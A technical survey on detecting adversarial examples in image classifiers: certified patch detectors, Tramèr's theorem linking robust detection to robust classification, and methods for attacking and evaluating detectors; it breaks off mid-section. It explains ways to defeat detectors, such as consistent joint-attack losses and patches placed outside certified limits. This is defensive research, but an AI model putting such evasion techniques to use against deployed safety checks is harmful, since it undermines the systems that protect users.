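The proof uses an idea from Minority Reports. A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can cover each part of the image in turn and classify every masked copy. Every patch the attacker may use must lie completely inside at least one mask. In the simplest version, the detector rejects the image unless the classifier gives the full image and all the masked copies the same label.

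Let $x_M$ be the image $x$ with mask $M$ over it, and let $C$ be the classifier. Suppose that $x$ is a clean image with the correct label $y$, and that $C(x_M) = y$ for every mask. An attacker adds a patch, which turns $x$ into $x'$ and changes the label to some wrong class $t$. At least one mask, $H$, hides the whole patch. The two images differ only under $H$, so their masked copies are identical, and

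$$C(x'_H) = C(x_H) = y \neq t = C(x')$$

The masked copy disagrees with the full image, so the detector rejects it. The attacker may know everything about the system and have unlimited computing power, because no choice of patch can affect the copy that hides it. (Tramèr's proof linking detection to classification doesn't cover patches, because it measures changes by distance, and two patches in different places don't add up to one allowed patch.)

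Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds. A defender needs the true labels to compute it, so it indicates how well the system should do on similar images but does not guarantee a correct label for any particular new image.

The size of the masks determines how many copies the classifier has to process. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows that each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide to ensure that one of them hides the whole patch, where $p$ is the width of the patch and $s$ is the number of pixels the mask moves at each step. For a 32-pixel patch and steps of 32, the masks must be at least 63 pixels wide. The first mask then covers pixels 0 to 62 and the second covers 32 to 94. A patch that starts at pixel 31 ends at 62, so the first mask hides it, and the second mask hides a patch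 that starts at 32.

On an image 224 pixels wide, the 63-pixel masks start at 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160. The last of these ends at pixel 222, one pixel short of the edge, so a final mask starts at 161. With seven positions per axis, there are 7 × 7 = 49 masked copies. Each mask hides about 8% of the image to guard against a patch that covers 2%. Widening the masks to 64 pixels allows steps of 33, which need only six positions per axis and 36 copies.

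### Making certified detection practical

Minority Reports moves the mask one pixel at a time and makes it two pixels wider than the patch. Wherever the patch is, all nine masks in some 3 by 3 block of neighboring positions cover it, so the detector can tolerate a few mistakes. A block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, leaving out the lowest value, exceeds a threshold, and abstains otherwise. The detector rejects an image if its blocks vote for different classes, and it certifies a clean image only if every block votes for the correct class.

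With one threshold, the system accepted and correctly labeled 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and had a certified accuracy of 43.8% against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. Another threshold lowered the first figure to 78.8% but raised certified accuracy to 77.6%. The defense was "extremely ineffective" unless the classifier was trained on partly covered images.

Moving one pixel at a time is too slow for large images. Han and colleagues calculated that a 2% patch on a 224-pixel image would require 36,481 classifications, or about 49 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. Later detectors reduced this computation in different ways.

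*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) masks features instead of pixels. Its network computes each feature from a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. The network computes the features once, and the detector then masks them in every possible position. The detector ignores low-confidence disagreements, which prevents some false alarms, but the proof then requires every masked prediction to be confident as well as correct. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 28.0% to 39.0%.

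ScaleCert keeps only the most active positions in an early layer, typically the top 10% to 20%. A mask can affect those positions only if it overlaps the parts of the image that feed them. After merging nearby masks, one version used 25 masks and took 219 milliseconds per image.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) uses a vision transformer, which divides an image into square pieces and lets them exchange information. The detector hides an area by preventing the other pieces from using it. With pieces 16 pixels wide, the image is 14 pieces across, and a 32-pixel adversarial patch touches at most three pieces along each axis, so a mask of 3 by 3 pieces can cover it. This mask has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions.

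| Detector | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2% patch |
|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | 55.4% |
| PatchCensor | 67.1% or 69.4% |

Both of PatchCensor's figures come from the same test in its paper. Much of the improvement across the table comes from better classifiers. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Qilin Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the PatchGuard++ rule to a newer classifier, which raised the rule's certified accuracy from 39.0% to 61.4%. They also describe ScaleCert's guarantee as not deterministic, unlike those of the other two.

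Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8%, the same as without the detector, but this figure does not account for false alarms. The detector accepts an image only if all the predictions agree, so it accepts and correctly labels exactly the clean images that count toward certified accuracy. It therefore rejects between 15% and 18% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

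### Detecting the patch or recovering the label

Certified recovery goes further than detection by guaranteeing the correct label despite the patch. Chiang and colleagues built the first such defense, which calculates the full range of outputs a patch could cause. For 5-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, it had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and labeled fewer than half of clean images correctly.

PatchCleanser does much better by masking twice. If the copies with one mask get different labels, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask in every position, one at a time. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. This works if the clean image keeps its correct label under any two masks. When the first mask hides the patch, only clean content is left, so the correct label survives every second mask.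 When the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks hides it and restores the correct label, so a wrong label can't survive.

With a vision transformer and a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Xiang and colleagues also ran Minority Reports with the same masks. Its certified accuracy reached 74.3% at its best setting, but at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both systems had a certified accuracy of around 60%. The advantage of detection in this test thus came from accepting more false alarms.

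Detection takes a more predictable amount of computation than PatchCleanser. With 36 masks, it always needs 36 masked predictions. PatchCleanser usually needs only a few more on clean images, but it can need up to 36 × 36 = 1,296. It averaged 672 milliseconds per clean image with 36 masks, and 79 milliseconds with a much smaller set of masks that lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

A detector also lets an attacker force a rejection whenever they like. A sticker on a road sign could make a car hand control to its driver every time it passes, and a driverless car has no one to take over. On the other hand, no method can recover the label if the patch covers the object.

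### More certificates, more false alarms

The basic proof fails if the classifier mislabels even one masked copy of the clean image. Qilin Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels as 100 km/h when certain masks cover it. An attacker who puts the patch under one of those masks may be able to make the classifier label every masked copy as 100 km/h.

HiCert handles many of these cases by also using confidence. It certifies a clean image if every mislabeled masked copy has confidence below a threshold $\tau$. It rejects an input if any masked copy has a different label from the full image, or has the same label with confidence below $\tau$. When an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, the mask that covers the patch produces the same copy as it would on the clean image. If that copy's label is correct, it differs from the attacker's label, and if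 it is wrong, its confidence is below $\tau$. HiCert rejects the input in both cases.

These are the results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch and a classifier that is 82.5% accurate on clean images:

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correctly labeled clean images rejected | Clean images accepted with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
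| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Certified accuracy here includes clean images that the detector rejects, as long as the underlying classifier labels them correctly. At $\tau = 1$, HiCert would reject everything and score 82.5%. Tramèr's definition requires the system to accept the clean image and label it correctly. The last column is the relevant one for that definition, and there HiCert does worse than plain agreement at every threshold shown.

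The extra certificates may still be worthwhile where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Qilin Zhou and colleagues attacked the detectors with real patches and got past plain agreement on more than a quarter of ImageNet images at each of three patch sizes. With 32-pixel patches, they succeeded on almost all the images that plain agreement couldn't certify, so a missing certificate usually meant a real weakness. In one comparison, plain agreement protected 67.2% of images and HiCert, at $\tau = 0.8$, protected 94%.

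PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean images and can't confirm the label of an image that already has a harmful patch. If the clean image is certified, the copy that hides the patch gets the correct label, so the patched image fails the agreement test. *MRCert* (Qilin Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking combinations of up to four masks, which lets the system tell clean images from patched ones and use a different test for each. With 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, MRCert had a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched images, while an earlier method, PatchCURE, failed completely. However, the amount of computation grows quickly, because 36 masks give 666 combinations of one or two masks but 7,806 of up to three.

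### Outside the certificate's limits

All of these guarantees depend on the size, shape and number of patches. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 31 ends at pixel 63. Of the 49 masks described above, the first stops at pixel 62 and the second starts at pixel 32, so neither hides the patch completely and the proof no longer applies. One exposed column of pixels may not be enough for a successful attack, but a larger patch leaves more exposed.

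The limit applies to the sticker's size in image pixels, not its physical size. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide from 20 meters away is about 64 pixels wide from 10 meters. A defender can use larger masks to allow for this, but larger masks hide more of the picture. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for 64-pixel patches and 20.5% for 112-pixel patches.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also falls when it has to cover other shapes or more than one patch. Allowing any rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, instead of only squares, lowered it from 68.2% to 49.8% in a test on 500 ImageNet images. Two 1% squares lowered it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square. If the defender plans for only one patch, an attacker can put stickers in opposite corners, and every masked copy will still contain at least one.

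A faint change to the whole image avoids the guarantee in the same way, because part of the change remains in every copy. An attacker could add up the loss over all 49 copies, as Carlini and Wagner did with copies of a network under dropout. The real attacks on HiCert and plain agreement stayed within the certificate's limits, so they don't measure this risk.

Object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, are harder to protect. A patch may make a person disappear from the output instead of changing a label. Disagreement between masked copies is weaker evidence of an attack, because the mask itself can hide a small object. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), certified defenses for object detectors require strict assumptions and a preset size and number of patches. Most other defenses try to locate the patch, use prior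 knowledge of what patches look like, or use generative models. They offer no guarantee against an attacker who knows about them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) adds that a shortage of patch datasets for comparing detectors is slowing work on defenses.

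## Why robust detection implies robust classification

The certificates for patch detectors don't cover an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. For such attacks, Tramèr proved a much less encouraging result in 2022, showing how to turn any detector that withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier is far too slow to use. But because it exists, a claim that a detector is highly robust implies that a highly robust classifier is possible, and researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be.

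### Robust accuracy with detection

Let $f$ be the classifier and detector combined, which returns either a label or $\bot$, for "reject". Its robust risk with detection at distance $\epsilon$ is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \epsilon\right]$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $y$ its correct label and $d$ the distance. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. Suppose a system rejects or mislabels 8 of 100 clean images, and an accepted but mislabeled version exists for 22 of the other 92. Its robust accuracy with detection is then 70%. Ordinary robust accuracy is stricter, because every altered version must get the correct label.

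### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier first passes the image $\hat{x}$ to the detector. If the detector accepts it, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches for an image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If no such image exists, it guesses.

For example, suppose the inputs are points on a number line, with a clean point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 5. The detector labels inputs within 1 of 0 as A and inputs within 1 of 5 as B, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move a point by up to 3 can turn 0 into anything from −3 to 3. The detector labels part of that range A and rejects the rest. Likewise, it labels part of the range from 2 to 8 B and rejects the rest, so it is robust at distance 3.

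The classifier should then be robust at distance 1.5. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 1.4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from −0.1 to 2.9. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between −0.1 and 1, so the classifier returns A. The search would have to reach 4 to find an input labeled B, so it would have to start from 2.5 or beyond. An attacker limited to 1.5 can't move the input that far from 0.

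The general proof works the same way. Take a clean image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and any altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label must be correct. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but

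$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust at this distance and accepts $x'$, so it must give $x'$ the correct label. The classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as the detector's, since it copies every label the detector gives.

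Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because a message such as 011 is not a valid code word. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest code word, so 010 becomes 000. Clean images correspond to the code words, and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits.

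The search makes the classifier slow. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values usually has nine options within the search distance of 4/255. That gives about $9^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### From a classifier to a detector

The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, the new detector rejects an image $\hat{x}$ if the classifier gives any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it a different label. Suppose the detector accepted a mislabeled $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of a clean original $x$. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier must give it the wrong label, or the detector would have rejected $\hat{x}$. But if the classifier is robust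 around $x$, it gives the halfway image the correct label, so the detector can't have accepted $\hat{x}$.

Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which doesn't always exist under some measures. If distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel, and the result fails for a budget of one. The result holds for L2 and L-infinity distance when pixel values can vary continuously.

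Converting a classifier into a detector also lowers accuracy on clean images. On the number line, a classifier that returns A below 2.5 and B above it becomes a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 4. The detector would reject another clean point of class A at 2, even though the classifier would label it correctly. In general, the detector's accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 95% clean and 75% robust accuracy would become a detector that accepts and correctly labels only 75% of clean images.

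Neither conversion needs more training data, because both use the original system as it is. Known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too, except limits that come from computing time, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast classifier. For example, if no classifier for some task can exceed 60% robust accuracy at distance 1, no detector can exceed 60% at distance 2. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance as half the classifier's instead of twice, which seems to be a slip.)

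### Checking published claims

Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with at least 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 30% at 1.45. Either Miller and colleagues had made a large advance in robust classification that they did not report, or a better attack would break their detector.

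Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers gave only separate error rates, so he added them up:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) \leq \text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}$$

For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues wrongly rejected up to 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed up to 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4, and its classifier mislabeled 5% of clean images. These errors add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. The best classifier at distance 2 reached a robust accuracy of 10%. The sum can count the same image twice, so the detector's robust accuracy may be higher than 56%.

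Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows some of them, along with the two that didn't.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and colleagues (local intrinsic dimensionality) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
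| Yin and colleagues (one detector per class) | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues (noise and step count) | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues (log-odds test) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
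| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the twelve as implying robustness "far beyond the state-of-the-art", but that hardly fits a two-point difference like that of Yu and colleagues. The check also treats results against particular attacks as if they held against every attack, which some researchers, such as Ma and colleagues, never claimed. In such cases, the check shows only that the published detection rate doesn't measure security.

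Classifiers have improved since, so a claim that looked impossible in 2022 might look reasonable now. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large network mostly on images from a diffusion model and reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of the best results published. The results of Lee and colleagues for the Mahalanobis detector imply 81% at 10/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the newer classifier has at most 75% at 10/255, and the detector still fails the check. Smaller gaps may have closed, such as the one for the density and dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which implied 43% at a distance where the best classifier had reached 36%.

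Passing the check, however, is not evidence that a detector is secure, because the check can only identify claims of robustness that are implausibly high, and lower claims can also be false. The log-odds test passed easily, with 66% against 79%, but the logit-matching attack had already cut its true robust accuracy with detection to about zero at the same budget.

### Certified detectors

Certified systems allow a cleaner comparison because better attacks can't lower a certified result. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) added an "abstain" class to a classifier and proved for individual images that no change within the budget could make it accept a wrong label.

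They used interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and upper bound on the value of each unit in the network. If $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every logit. The method never certifies an unsafe image, but it may fail to certify a safe one because the ranges can be wider than what an attacker can achieve.

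An image with correct label $y$ is safe if, for every wrong class $k$ and every change within the budget,

$$\max\left(Z_y - Z_k, \; Z_{\text{abstain}} - Z_k\right) \geq 0$$

Suppose the logit for the correct class, "cat", can range from 1 to 4, the logit for "dog" from 2 to 3, and the logit for "abstain" from 3.5 to 5. An attacker may be able to push "dog" above "cat", but never above "abstain". The system with an abstain class can therefore certify this image, even though an ordinary certified classifier couldn't.

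Tramèr compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier from 2020 at half the budget:

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The close match fits the idea that detection gains about a factor of two in distance and little else. But it comes from only two pairs of numbers, and Tramèr considers the theorem less informative here. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every possible change, so it would not be surprising if slow certified classifiers beat fast ones. The detector also performed poorly on clean images, getting 55.6% of them wrong at the smaller budget and 66.4% at the larger one, according to Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

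A later detector probably beats the 2020 classifier. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) used several abstain classes and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5% over a single one. In principle, one more layer could merge these classes into one without changing any decision, but each extra layer widens the calculated ranges. In a toy example with 400 points, they certified 14 points through two abstain classes and failed on 13. With the extra layer and a single abstain class, they certified 8 and failed on 21. If the 5% gain meant five percentage points on top of 37%, the detector would beat the 2020 classifier's 39%. This would be consistent with the theorem, which would then imply a better but slow classifier.

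A certified classifier can also serve as a detector by rejecting every image it can't certify. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a method that is guaranteed to catch every adversarial example within the budget this way, although it may also flag some clean images. This is a practical version of Tramèr's second conversion that replaces the infeasible search with a certificate.

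### What the factor of two is worth

The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at a distance of 4/255, which implies that a slow detector could achieve the same accuracy at twice that distance, 8/255. The best ordinary classifier at 8/255 reached about 67% at the time, so the option to reject inputs could have added about 12 percentage points.

In *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), Palumbo, Guo and colleagues tried to achieve this gain. Their system trains on the unlabeled, possibly altered test images as well as the training data, then rejects an image if PGD can find a nearby one that gets a different label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 73.9%. They took the fact that this was below the 79% ceiling as a sign that their evaluation was reliable, but the log-odds test had passed the same check.

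The ceiling also doesn't strictly apply, because the theorem concerns a fixed system that an attacker can examine, and here the attacker had to train stand-ins for the final model. When Palumbo and colleagues left the test images out of the training, robust accuracy fell only slightly, to 72.5%. A fixed, adversarially trained model that could reject images reached only 63.4% against an attacker with access to it. Much of the advantage may therefore come from denying the attacker access to the final model.

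### Rejecting images that have barely changed

Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting a clean image as a mistake, but rejecting an image with one slightly altered pixel as a success. A system can therefore score well by rejecting images that have barely changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to be less confident on altered images and rejects those with low confidence. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made CCAT reject the image.

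Chen and colleagues therefore require a correct label for every change up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget, and allow rejection only for larger changes. With $\alpha = 0$, this is robust accuracy with detection, and with $\alpha = 1$, it is ordinary robust accuracy. The table shows how three methods perform on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 as the requirement becomes stricter. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

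| Method | Must label clean images correctly | Also changes up to 0.015 | Also changes up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 83.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, rejects low confidence | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| TRADES, rejects if PGD finds another label nearby | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The last method, from Chen and colleagues, is again Tramèr's second conversion with PGD in place of an exhaustive search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 57%, compared with 50% for the same kind of classifier with a confidence threshold. These figures are not guaranteed, because PGD can miss a nearby label, but Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically to force rejections and to get wrong labels accepted.

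They also proved how much rejection can help under the stricter requirement. Take a classifier with two classes and reject everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. The resulting error is at most the original classifier's robust error at distance

$$\epsilon' = \max\left((\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon, \; (1 - \delta)\,\epsilon\right)$$

The two terms are equal at $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives the smallest possible distance, $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\,\epsilon/2$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Tramèr's $\epsilon/2$. If the system must correctly label changes up to half the budget ($\alpha = 1/2$), it needs a classifier that is robust at three quarters of the budget. With $\alpha = 1$, rejection gives no advantage. No system can beat this bound in the worst case, so rejection can offer at most a factor of two, and that factor shrinks as needless rejections become less acceptable.

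### Whether more computation would help

The plausibility check assumes that a slow robust classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. Tramèr points out that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data rather than computing power. The classifier in his proof also uses unlimited computation only to classify an image, not during training, which should make it weaker still.

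Language models provide some evidence against this assumption. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported that attacks on reasoning models generally succeeded less often when the models used more computation to answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. For image classifiers, the evidence supports Tramèr. Croce and colleagues (2022) tested defenses that do extra work on each input and found that none improved on fixed classifiers, although all were slower.

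*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that extra computation can help in principle, by constructing a task in which a system that keeps computing after it sees the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial. The task is also generative, so a question can have many correct answers.

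For classification, they found a relationship more like Tramèr's. Either there is a defense that correctly labels or flags attacks, or there is a single attack that fools every defender and looks like ordinary data to all of them. This holds when the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. The proof requires each input to have one correct label, because otherwise two systems could disagree without either being wrong. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover this setting, since the attacker may submit any input, everyone's computing power is limited, and the defender looks at how often it flags whole batches.

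The theorem also doesn't cover patches. The attacker's patch and the change made by the classifier's search may lie in different places, so the step that added two distances of $\epsilon/2$ has no equivalent. Certified patch defenses still show a similar gap between detection and classification. The simplest detector needs the classifier to predict the correct label under any one mask, while PatchCleanser needs it to do so under any two masks to recover the label.

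## How to test a detector and report the result

A detector can pass Tramèr's plausibility check and still be easy to evade, so its designers also have to attack it. Before they start, they should state what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the input.

The attacker's budget must be small enough that the altered image still shows its original class. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, at a false positive rate of at most 20%. Tramèr noted that this budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. The attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which the detector can't reliably flag without also flagging clean images. The attack's low success rate therefore suggests that it was weak.

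### The order of the attacks

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used up to three attacks on each detector. The result of each attack determines whether the next is worth running.

| Attack | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| On the classifier alone | Stop. Attackers who know more can use the same attack. | Attack the classifier and detector jointly. |
| On classifier and detector jointly | Test whether attacks transfer from a copy. | Check that the attack was competent. If it was, a transfer attack will fail too. |
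| Transfer from a copy | Keeping the detector's parameters secret doesn't protect it. | Secrecy may help, at least against this attack. |

The attack on the classifier alone should be a strong iterative one, because most detectors that catch the fast gradient sign method or JSMA fail against stronger attacks. Trying several confidence settings also makes sense, since high-confidence examples evaded feature squeezing and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector even though the attack was not designed to evade either.

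For the transfer test, the evaluator trains a copy the same way as the original, on separate data of similar size and quality. If the detector is a separate model, the attacker gets the real classifier and has to copy only the detector, so the test measures what the detector adds. If one network both classifies inputs and detects adversarial examples, the evaluator compares the result with a transfer attack on an undefended classifier.

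A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. If a defense's claimed robust accuracy is 40% and a transfer attack succeeds 45% of the time, accuracy under attack is still 55%. This seems to support the claim, even if a direct attack would succeed every time.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers use strong attacks, show that joint attacks fail, report both true and false positive rates, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code. Most of the papers they examined followed none of this advice. Practice had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied.

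### When a joint attack fails

Nearly all of those thirteen defenses had also been tested against an adaptive attack in their original evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all thirteen. Many of the original attacks reused a method that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it enough to the new one.

A common mistake was to maximize a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Suppose the loss is the wrong label's lead over the other logits plus the margin by which the image passes the detector. An image with a lead of 15 that misses the detector's threshold by 4 scores 15 − 4 = 11, while an image with a lead of 1 that passes by 1 scores 2. The first image scores higher even though the detector rejects it and the second image fools both the classifier and the detector. A better optimizer wouldn't help, because the loss itself favors the wrong image.

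Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One way to repair the example is to maximize the smaller of the two margins:

$$L(x') = \min\left(Z(x')_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i, \;\; \tau - s(x')\right)$$

The two images now have losses of −4 and 1. The loss is positive only when the classifier returns the wrong label $t$ and the detector accepts the image. A consistent loss is necessary but not always enough, because it can still be hard to optimize if the two margins have very different scales.

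Their other advice is mostly to keep attacks simple, because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack failed. An attacker should include the whole defense in the gradient calculation where possible, concentrate on the parts that matter most, and add a new term to the loss only after a simpler attack has failed.

An attack may be too weak if it sometimes fails with no limit on distortion, or if it adapts to the defense but does not do clearly better than an attack that ignores it. Mixup inference, a defense that blends each image with others before classifying it, had an accuracy of 63% on CIFAR-10 under an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% under the original adaptive attack, which averaged the perturbations from several weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated gradients through the blending step, which cut accuracy to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same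 classifier without the defense.

They also argued that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defense, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still insecure. AI agents can now do some of this design work. On *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defenses and 87% of simplified teaching versions. Current agents can probably do better.

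### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can also test the attack itself on a system that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe how to build such a system from the original defense.

Evaluators can test an attack by checking whether it finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. For each clean image, they draw many altered copies from well inside the perturbation budget and at least one from its edge. They replace only the classifier's last layer and train the new one to label the inner copies 0 and the edge copies 1. If the new layer labels them all correctly, each edge copy is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and its label differs from the clean image's. They then run the attack on this modified classifier. The attack passes if it finds an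 adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

A detector requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image must also pass the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues redraw it until it does. But the detector was designed for a different task and may reject hardly anything here, so an attack that ignores it could still pass the test. The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions, so the planted image is one that the detector would normally flag, and the attack has to find an image that is both mislabeled and flagged. An attack that passes both versions probably takes the detector into account.

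The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed, including those of all three detectors in the study: the log-odds test, trapdoors, and a detector by Yang and colleagues. This last detector had been tested with an attack that ignored the detector and succeeded in only 26% of regular tests and 63% of inverted ones. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced that attack with one that also matched the features of a clean image. The new attack scored 99% and cut the detector's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

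Failing the test means that the attack was too weak to show whether the defense is secure. Passing doesn't prove that the defense is secure, because flawed evaluations can pass too. In one, the attack moved images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier labels every clean image correctly. Another flawed evaluation passed because the test was too easy, with random changes alone succeeding more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every attack with a random search. The test needs changes for classifiers without an ordinary last layer, such as those that use nearest neighbors.

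### Comparing the measures

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the evaluator reports the wrong number. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and fools the classifier every time. A detector gives the clean and altered versions these scores, spread evenly within each range:

| Score | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 760 |
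| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 150 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 700 | 50 |

The usual measures give very different impressions of this detector:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.6 | 85% |
| AUC | 0.88 |
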